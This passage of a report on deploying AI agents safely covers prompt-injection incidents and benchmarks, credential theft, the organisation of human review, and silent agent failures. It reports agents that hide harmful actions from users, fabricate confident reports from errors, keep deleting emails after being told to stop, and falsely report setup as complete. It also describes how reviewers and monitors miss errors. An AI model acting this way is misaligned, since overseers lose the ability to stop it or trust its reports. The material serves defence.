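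These papers show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen. A real case of altered instructions came to light in November 2026. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, an add-on that removes restrictions from OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. The security company Check Point found that Haiou also permanently changed the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent inserted advertisements for another company's AI service. Haiou made this change with ordinary sentences in configuration files, which malware scanners may not flag. A deployer can protect against this by storing a copy of the approved instructions where the agent can't edit it and comparing the agent's current instructions with that copy before each run.

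### The Salesloft Drift breach

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't need to influence the agent. Drift, a chat agent for company websites, belongs to the sales software company Salesloft. To record enquiries from potential customers, Drift connected to its users' other systems, often their customer databases at Salesforce. It connected using access tokens, which let one program use another without a password.

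The investigation summarised in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. The video company Brightcove warned its customers that the stolen material might include passwords they had sent in support messages.

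Google told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number is probably between these figures, since the first includes all possible victims and the second only those that had come forward.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September, after replacing its credentials, improving its logs, shortening sessions on internal systems and limiting privileges to what each function needed. Salesloft could have taken all of these measures before the breach.

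The breach also shows how narrow access can limit damage. The intruder used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the tokens could open only accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. The Salesforce connections gave access to much more, including support cases and user records.

Short-lived access tokens would have been only a partial defence, because the intruder also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. It is therefore also worth restricting an agent's credentials to known internet addresses, where the connected system allows it. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses.

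### Instagram's support assistant

In 2026 Meta had a different failure with an AI support assistant that could help people recover their Instagram accounts. Meta had introduced the assistant in March, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. Hijacked accounts included an old Obama White House account and one belonging to a senior member of the US Space Force.

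According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system sent password reset links to strangers because it did not properly check that the email address given in a reset request belonged to the account. Meta calls its figure for Nebraska an upper limit because some of the people who reset passwords may have been the accounts' real owners. The total is probably an upper limit for the same reason.

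Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users verify their identity. It said it would repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and would review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Two-factor login, which requires a code or device as well as a password, protected the accounts that used it.

People disagree about how much the AI was to blame. A security researcher told Krebs on Security (2026) that AI chatbots, like human support staff, are eager to help and easy to trick. Meta says the tool itself worked as intended and the fault was in separate code. Either way, the remedy for a deployer is much the same. If the software had compared the address with the one on file, it would have refused the request, however convincing the conversation was. Similarly, the telecom agent has no access to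 login details, because anyone who controls those details controls the account.

### How well defences against prompt injection work

The strongest models have become much harder to manipulate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test so far, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final reply. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

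Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. On the other hand, a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

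A support address that accepts unlimited messages gives an attacker those 200 attempts for free, so the caps on volume also help here.

Newer models do better against the same attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that by autumn 2026 attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then used groups of AI agents to search for new attacks and found ones that worked even against the most robust models they tested. More capable attacking models succeeded more often, so a deployer can't assume that an agent safe today will be safe next year. These results may overstate the risk, because the attacks aimed for harmless, irrelevant actions and a model might refuse an obviously harmful one.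 The researchers also switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini.

Open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were poor at resisting strangers' instructions in the same tests. Yet GLM-5.3 broke the fewest company rules of any model in the study by Lee and colleagues. Following an employer's rules and ignoring a stranger's instructions therefore seem to be separate abilities, and a company has to test for both.

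Deployers can also add defences around the model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them. Some rearrange the prompt to separate instructions from other material, some filter suspicious text, and others restrict what the agent can do. Many products appear effective because their makers test them against a fixed list of known attacks. The defences often did much worse when the attacks could adapt. PIGuard, a filter, blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. Most of the ten defences were either insecure or made the agent considerably less useful.

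Restrictions on actions held up best. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent can make, also withstood the adapted ones. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because Ma and colleagues deliberately gave their attacker a small budget. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which the attacker knows the restrictions, and leaves open whether such defences would survive it.

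Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the agent to decide what to do from the material. "Deal with this email" is such a task, and most of a support agent's work is like this. The telecom company could instead use one agent to read each email and fill in a short form with fixed choices, such as "billing question" or "change tariff". A second agent, which never sees the email, would act on the form. An attacker could still get the wrong box ticked, but could not add a new kind of action. Customers whose requests don't fit the form would have to wait for a person.

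## Organising human review that catches errors

Even with tight limits on its tools, an agent makes some mistakes that only a person would recognise, so the obvious response is to have people check its work. For the telecom company's agent, this is a very large job. Glancing at an action takes about 30 seconds, but judging a refund means opening the account and comparing the bill with what the customer wrote, which takes more like two minutes:

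10,000 actions × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or 333 hours a day
333 ÷ 8 ≈ 42 eight-hour shifts

The work also continues at night and at weekends, so each seat must be filled 168 hours a week. An employee on a 40-hour contract works about 34 hours after holidays, illness and training, so each seat needs about five people. The company would have to fill 14 seats, so it would need about 70 reviewers for a single agent. If each case involves five actions and takes a person ten minutes, the same 70 people could answer the customers themselves.

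*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails. A deployer therefore has to choose which cases people review.

The number of cases the company has to review depends partly on which product it buys. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. At the telecom company, that difference would be 960 reviews a day, or 32 hours of work. The second system was probably better at identifying the cases it would get wrong, an ability a buyer can test before signing a contract.

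### Choosing between approval, monitoring and later review

The choice depends on how severe an error would be, whether the company could reverse it, and how new the situation is.

- **Approval before action** suits errors that would be severe and hard to undo.
- **Live monitoring** suits harm that builds up over minutes or hours, if someone watching could stop it in time.
- **Review after the fact** suits errors that are minor or that the company can reverse.

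When the company adds a tool, changes the model or sees an unfamiliar kind of request, it should supervise more closely than severity alone would justify. It should continue until it has reviewed enough cases to know the error rate. The table applies the rule to the invented deployments.

| Action | Worst likely result | Reversible? | New? | Kind of review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop someone after a camera alert | Injury or death | No | No | Approval, with separate evidence |
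| Cancel a phone line | Customer loses her number | Hardly | No | Approval |
| Use a new claim about a coat | Thousands of people misled | No | Yes | Approval of the claim, not of every message |
| Refunds in the first week of a new bill format | Hundreds of wrong payments | Partly | Yes | Live monitoring |
| Refund of €38 on a familiar bill | Small loss | Yes | No | Review of a sample |

People also seem to examine a whole plan more critically than a single step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must arise because some requests are harmless and some plans are merely not to the user's taste. Still, a manager has more to consider when approving one rule for choosing an audience than when approving the 900th message.

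Sending more cases to a reviewer can even make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer of 125 actions by a programming agent, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity *C*, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. For cases beyond *C*:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (cases so far − *C*))

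In Turan's simulation, with a reviewer capacity of 25 cases, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42% got through when the software sent only the riskiest 64%. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the percentages mean little, but the simulation also shows how someone could attack a deployer by sending 50 harmless requests and then a malicious one. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system passed 88% of routine requests to the reviewer, and failed when it passed on only 26%.

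### How large a sample has to be

Most of the agent's actions will get at most a later review of a sample. If a share *p* of actions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one action in 1,000 is wrong, a company that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one error must review about 3,000 cases (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999). At two minutes per case, that takes about 100 hours.

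If reviewers find no errors in a sample of *n* cases, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 cases, that upper limit is 1%, or 100 errors a day. At the 0.5% error rate assumed for this agent, or 50 errors a day, a sample of 300 would contain no errors 22% of the time.

Both formulas assume that reviewers recognise every error in the cases they check. If they catch only half, the company needs to review 6,000 cases instead of 3,000, and finding no errors in 300 cases shows only that the error rate is probably below 2%.

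The formulas also assume that errors are independent, but an agent's errors tend to cluster, so it helps to spread the sample over time. Suppose the agent misreads a new bill format one Thursday and gets 500 of that day's 10,000 actions wrong. A company that reviews 43 random cases every day has an 89% chance of including at least one of these errors in Thursday's sample. If it instead reviews 300 cases each week, all from Monday, it will see none of them.

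### Random samples and risky cases

A company can find more errors by checking the actions where errors are most likely. Suppose that 500 of the telecom agent's 10,000 daily actions have a known warning sign, such as a refund close to the limit or a customer writing for the second time, and that these 500 include 30 of the day's 50 errors. The other 20 errors would be spread over the remaining 9,500 actions.

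| How the company picks 300 cases | Errors in the sample, on average | What it can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from all 10,000 | 1.5 | A rough overall error rate |
| All from the 500 risky actions | 18 | Many errors to correct, but nothing about the other 9,500 actions |
| 200 risky, 100 random from the rest | 12 | Errors to correct and, over several weeks, the overall rate |

The mixed sample is best for most deployers. Reviewing the risky cases lets staff correct mistakes quickly, but those cases are picked using warning signs from errors that someone has already noticed. For example, "customer has two lines" would not have been a warning sign before someone found that the agent misread bills for two lines. The random cases can reveal unexpected errors. Over 30 days they add up to 3,000, which gives a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one in 1,000 of those actions.

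The company must not simply add the two groups together. Twelve errors in 200 risky cases is a rate of 6%, twelve times the agent's true rate. To estimate the overall rate, it has to weight each group by its real size:

(500 × error rate in risky cases + 9,500 × error rate in the rest) ÷ 10,000

At two minutes each, the 300 daily reviews take ten hours, which two people can share, but it is harder to ensure that they notice the errors.

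### Why reviewers miss errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in automated industrial plants. As *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises it, automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need to do it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that if a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, hasty approvals may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which could make the next reviewer less careful.

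That loop is a hypothesis, but experiments have measured several of the weaknesses behind it. Automation bias has some of the largest effects. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved without help.

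Falling vigilance is a separate weakness that affects people even when no machine suggests an answer. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Errors are even rarer for someone reviewing an agent with a 0.5% error rate, at one case in 200.

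Repeated requests also cause approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. To measure it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

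Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer that it compared with these testers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so employees, who have more to lose, may be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and each dangerous command was supposed to be obvious.

The evidence on loss of skill is mixed. Sánchez cites a Polish study of doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those they later did without it. The study compared two periods, so other changes may explain the drop.

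Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. Inexperienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. Experienced doctors found them in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest loss of skill. Customer support staff may also lose different skills, so a deployer should measure skill loss among its own staff instead of assuming it.

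### Confident reviewers and better displays

Reviewers often don't know they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, much as an AI agent can issue a wrong refund without raising an error message. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

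They fixed 28% of these silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company should therefore favour reviewers who know the work, such as former billing staff, over those whose experience is mainly with AI agents.

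A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a failed check, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

The evidence for better displays, a popular remedy, is disappointing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could read every step the agent took, but they still got the cost of family aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant ordering a pizza believed a log entry that said three items were in the basket, although the browser showed two.

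The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (an effect of 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely improved (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The study had 12 participants, so these estimates are rough. Judging by the pizza order, a simpler improvement would be to show reviewers the actual bill or basket next to the agent's account of it.

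### How habits change with experience

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, experienced programmers approved each step less often than new users did, and interrupted the agent more often. The most common reason for interrupting the agent, in 32% of cases, was to give it missing technical context or correct it. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. This looks like sensible delegation, though the study could not establish whether people interrupted at the right moments, and experienced users may interrupt more often only because they attempt harder tasks. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, which leaves a returning user with much more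 to check.

Newer figures from the same product look less like evidence of careful monitoring. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of command-line users had set up rules that approved most commands in advance. Someone reviewing strangers' refunds has less reason to be careful than these programmers, who can test the agent's work and will usually suffer from its mistakes themselves.

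On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Agents in other deployments could usefully do the same. The telecom company could give its agent a queue for such questions, so that a doubtful case at 02:40 waits for an answer while the agent handles other customers.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

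A company can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and airport security services have long done it by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

Suppose the telecom company plants 100 wrong refunds among the cases its staff review, and they catch 60. In the same period they find three real errors in 1,000 random cases. A better estimate of the true number is:

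3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 errors in 1,000

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be 36–81%; if they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50–70%. A company with only a few reviewers should therefore combine several months of results before judging any one reviewer.

The planted errors have to be as difficult as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes how developers put 100 errors into psychology papers to test whether AI systems would find them. The first errors were so basic that the systems caught nearly all of them. To make good errors, the developers had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. For the telecom company, a useful test would be a refund whose summary leaves out the customer's second phone line, with the full bill one click away.

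The software must block each planted action whatever the reviewer decides, so that no customer is affected. Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not which cases contain them. Planting also makes errors more common, and Wolfe's results suggest this should help people notice the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss an error. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure stops working once people have a reason to manipulate it. A reviewer who loses pay for each missed error can protect herself by rejecting everything, so the company has to count wrong rejections too.

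### What else helps

Mitchell and colleagues list many other remedies. They present them as proposals drawn from earlier research, and the support for them varies.

In judge-first review, the reviewer reads the customer's email and the bill and records "refund" or "no refund" before seeing what the agent chose. In the 02:40 case, a reviewer who first reads "duplicate charge" will look for two equal amounts and find them. Starting with the bill gives the reviewer a better chance of noticing the two phone numbers. The mammography results are a strong reason to try this method. It takes longer, and people may dislike systems that make them think first, so the company should reserve it for severe cases and part of the random sample.

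**Breaks and rotation.** In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from 17% at the start of a session to 5% later. This supports short sessions, perhaps 40 cases before a reviewer moves to other work. But breaks alone won't fix a bad review process, since testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start.

**Time for each case.** In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing the defect accounts for part of the difference, and a forced delay would not make anyone read more carefully. The company should limit the number of cases a reviewer handles in an hour and never set a minimum number.

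Reviewers should be able to reverse the agent's decisions without asking a manager, and doing so shouldn't make them miss their own targets. Nobody should review work they profit from. If the retailer's marketing manager earns a bonus on coat sales, someone else should approve the claims about coats.

**Practice without the agent.** Reviewers need to keep doing the agent's work themselves. If the telecom company sends a random 5% of contacts straight to people for comparison, its reviewers can take turns answering them.

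Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They are replying to people who expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, as they did with search engines. The improvement from 28% to 51% does suggest that people can adapt somewhat when they are told how well they did. Most reviewers never get this feedback unless their employer plants errors or rechecks old cases.

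### Review by a second AI

A second AI could check every action without tiring and pass only the doubtful ones to people. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and did equally well in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that human testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed.

The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those that the AI missed, so adding their decisions to the AI's would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. As with camera alerts, a second check adds little when it fails on the same cases as the first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a better case, in which a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%, but their errors are independent, so only 8% of hazards get past both.

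The quality of AI review also depends on the kind of case. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that Anthropic's reviewer missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in a stress test of 128 ambiguous requests. Many risky changes got through because they were file edits, which the reviewer did not check. The two results are compatible, since a command that deletes a database is obviously dangerous, but whether an agent may restart a particular server depends on what its user meant. Most of a support agent's errors are of the second kind.

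In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI's ratings of answers to surgical patients came close to physicians' ratings. But the paper warns that errors can be correlated when one AI evaluates another, and that models may favour their own output. More encouragingly, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different models caught surprisingly different errors. A deployer should therefore use a reviewer from a different model family from the agent's, and give it the original bill as well as the agent's summary.

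The reviewer's instructions also matter. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI that checked drafts of company figures by looking up the original numbers. In 40 pairs of drafts, 30% contained an error. The AI made about seven fewer lookups per draft when its instructions put the error rate at 3%. Nine lookups caught every planted error, while one caught only a third. A company should therefore require a fixed set of checks and keep any claim that the agent is reliable out of the reviewer's instructions. But *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* finds that models told to look for one thing can leave out other dangers they would otherwise report.

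To calibrate an AI reviewer against people, the company can follow four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the cases that the AI flagged and another of those it passed.
2. Have two people judge each case separately, without seeing the AI's verdict.
3. Where the two disagree, settle the case and write down the rule that decided it.
4. Calculate how many errors the AI missed and how many correct actions it flagged, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

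The third step matters because it is often unclear whether an action is wrong. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions from three points of view, and it labelled 87 safe from the pragmatic one but only 45 from the cautious one. People with different attitudes to risk may disagree just as much.

People still need to check a random sample of the cases that the AI passed, though many companies will be tempted to skip them. Suppose the AI flags 400 of the telecom agent's 10,000 daily actions, including 40 of the 50 errors. People can review those 400 in about 13 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. But ten errors remain among the other 9,600 actions, a rate of about one in 1,000, so reviewers need to check roughly 3,000 of them at random to have a good chance of seeing one. If the agent and the AI checking it both misread bills for two lines, reviewers may find the problem only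 in that random sample.

### When human review makes things worse

Human review can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose an agent gets a share *p* of actions wrong, reviewers correct a share *s* of these errors, and they wrongly reverse a share *f* of the correct actions. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

For the telecom agent, *p* is 0.5%. If reviewers correct 60% of its errors but wrongly reverse 1% of its correct actions, then among 10,000 actions they remove 30 errors and add about 100. To reduce the total number of errors, they would have to wrongly reverse less than 0.3% of correct actions. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Wrongly delaying a hundred line cancellations may be justified if it stops one that would cut off a medical alarm.

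Studies of people working with AI give this objection some support. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial shows that giving people a good tool and the final say can lose much of the tool's accuracy. It doesn't show that hospitals could do without doctors, because a written case leaves out the work of examining a patient.

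A larger trial, of 105,934 women screened for breast cancer in Sweden, suggests that fewer, better-chosen reviews work better. An AI system sent most scans to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. Radiologists still read every scan but spent more of their time on the suspicious ones.

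Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits from agents that run without interruption, but the approval data support its point, and European law doesn't require approval of every action. The argument is strongest where the action is reversible, delay would harm the customer, and the reviewer sees only what the agent saw, as when an agent freezes an account during a suspected fraud. It fails where a person, such as an officer at the scene or an employee who phones the customer, can bring in new evidence, or where nobody could repair the damage.

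A company can run an experiment to find out whether staff approval reduces errors in its own reversible actions. For a month, it could let a random half of the refunds between €30 and €50 go through immediately and have staff approve the other half first. People who don't know which group each refund was in would then check a sample from both. If the approved refunds contain just as many errors, the staff who approved them would be more useful checking line cancellations.

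## Detecting silent failures, stopping the agent and repairing the harm

Reviewers can judge only the cases that reach them. They won't notice that an agent stopped answering emails on Tuesday, or that the program choosing their daily sample crashed a month ago. Such failures may produce no error message, so deployers have to look for them and decide in advance how to respond.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed record of silent failures. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant that has worked continuously since March 2026. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes overnight, and sends the results to its owner by chat. In eight weeks it had 22 incidents in which something was failing but every automatic indicator looked healthy. These failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and the system's 4,286 automated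 tests kept passing through most of this. About 70% of the failures were found by a person who read the output and thought it looked odd.

### Five ways an error stays hidden

Wu groups the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The production computer behaves differently from the developer's | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A monitoring program crashed on an unusual character and stayed off for seven days |
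| The design rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without it for five days |
| Software discards an error or strips out its cause | 5 | A used-up quota appeared for two days only as "Bad Gateway" |
| A language model turns an error into a believable report | 4 | An error page became news of a crisis |
| Someone skips a step, or the diagnostic tool is itself blocked | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

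In the backup case, the operating system was also blocking the tools that Wu used to investigate. The blocked tools returned empty results, which were recorded as normal in the diagnosis. A monitoring tool therefore has to distinguish an empty result from a blocked check.

The fourth class is specific to language models. Wu calls it *fail-plausible*, because the system turns an internal error into fluent but false output. In the clearest case, a nightly job used a language model to look for common themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character cut one request short, and the reply was an error page. The program wrote error messages to the same channel as its results, so it stored the error text as if it were a finding from the notes. When the model then looked for a theme in the stored findings, it wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI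 models. The system sent this to its owner as a routine digest. The most important repair was a tiny change that sent error messages to a separate channel.

The same could happen at the fictional telecom company. If the billing system returned an error page instead of a bill, the agent might tell a customer that her account shows no charges for March. The lookup tool should return either a bill in the expected format or an explicit failure that sends the case to a person.

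Wu also examined whether the system's governance checks, 827 automatic tests of its rules and configuration, could have prevented the first 15 incidents. They could have prevented none, and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had considered that kind of fault. Checks added afterwards blocked 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring, counting partial protection. Automatic checks are therefore good at keeping known faults from coming back, but someone has to read what the agent produces to find new ones. Wu sets aside half an hour a week for this.

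These figures describe one system with one operator. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, which had also helped build the system and write the paper, and nobody classified them independently. The study leaves out faults that the tests caught in time, which makes the tests look worse than they are. It also leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, so it may be missing the ones that go undetected longest.

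Other research suggests the problem isn't limited to Wu's system. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs across seven agent frameworks, focusing on security faults that passing tests can hide. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey in which no standard measure detected more than two of seven kinds of failure. In one example, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of outputs fell to less than a sixth of what it had been.

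The 70% figure may not apply to a company. Wu was both the user and the operator, and knew what a good digest looked like. A telecom customer sees one reply and has nothing to compare it with, so the company's own staff have to read the replies.

### Faults that come from running for a long time

Some faults appear only after an agent has worked for hours or weeks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs and found that planning and memory errors came to dominate as tasks grew longer.

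One such error is a forgotten instruction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the runtime replaces the older part with a summary (called compaction), which may leave out a rule. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Her large inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. Screenshots described on programmer Simon Willison's blog show the agent continuing its clear-out while she typed "Stop don't do anything" and then "STOP OPENCLAW". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she reportedly had to end the program on the host computer.

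Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the case with a test inbox. The agent made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made them in 30 of the 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule requiring approval. Repeating the rule in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. Across their wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average. When separate software stored the rules and added them back after each summary, more than 90% survived.

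Company rules are especially vulnerable to compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models and found no violations while the rule was in view, but violations in 30% of sessions after compaction. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. Chen used deliberately short summaries, so ordinary ones may lose less. Compaction didn't affect rules in the permanent instructions, which the runtime doesn't summarise.

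Ordinary quality scores may not reveal the loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, in real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Yet benchmark scores barely changed for models that can read very long texts.

*Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describes endless loops and filled storage. The researchers gave agents email, storage and the ability to run programs, then invited 20 colleagues to try to break them over two weeks. One tester told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and the exchange went on for at least nine days. When asked to keep watching a file, an agent started two background programs with no end point and reported "Setup Complete!". In a third test, about ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments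 disabled a mail server, and the agent never warned its owner that storage was filling up. Testers provoked all these failures, and the study doesn't estimate how often they would occur unprovoked.

Restarts are a more ordinary danger, because companies restart servers whenever they update software. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit. Of the 265 that needed to keep conversations or other records, 37.4% would lose them in a restart. Of the 56 systems that pause for a person's input and could be assessed, 23 would lose the paused request. After such a restart, a supervisor at the telecom company could find that a cancellation awaiting her approval had vanished.

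An agent that resumes its work may repeat the interrupted step, for example by paying a refund twice. Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems to test their predictions, and 14 of 16 predicted failures occurred. Their sample is public code, so the rates may differ in commercial products.

| Fault | Visible sign | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten instruction | The agent takes steps for which it used to ask permission | Keep rules in the permanent instructions; check after every summary that they are still there |
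| Endless loop | Messages keep flowing between the same two parties, but no case closes | A maximum number of exchanges, and an end date for every background job |
| Filled storage | Free space falls steadily; incoming emails bounce | An alarm at 80% full; limits on attachments and notes |
| Work lost or repeated at a restart | More cases opened than closed; missing approvals; two payments for one case | Store open cases outside the agent; give each payment a number that the payment system accepts only once |

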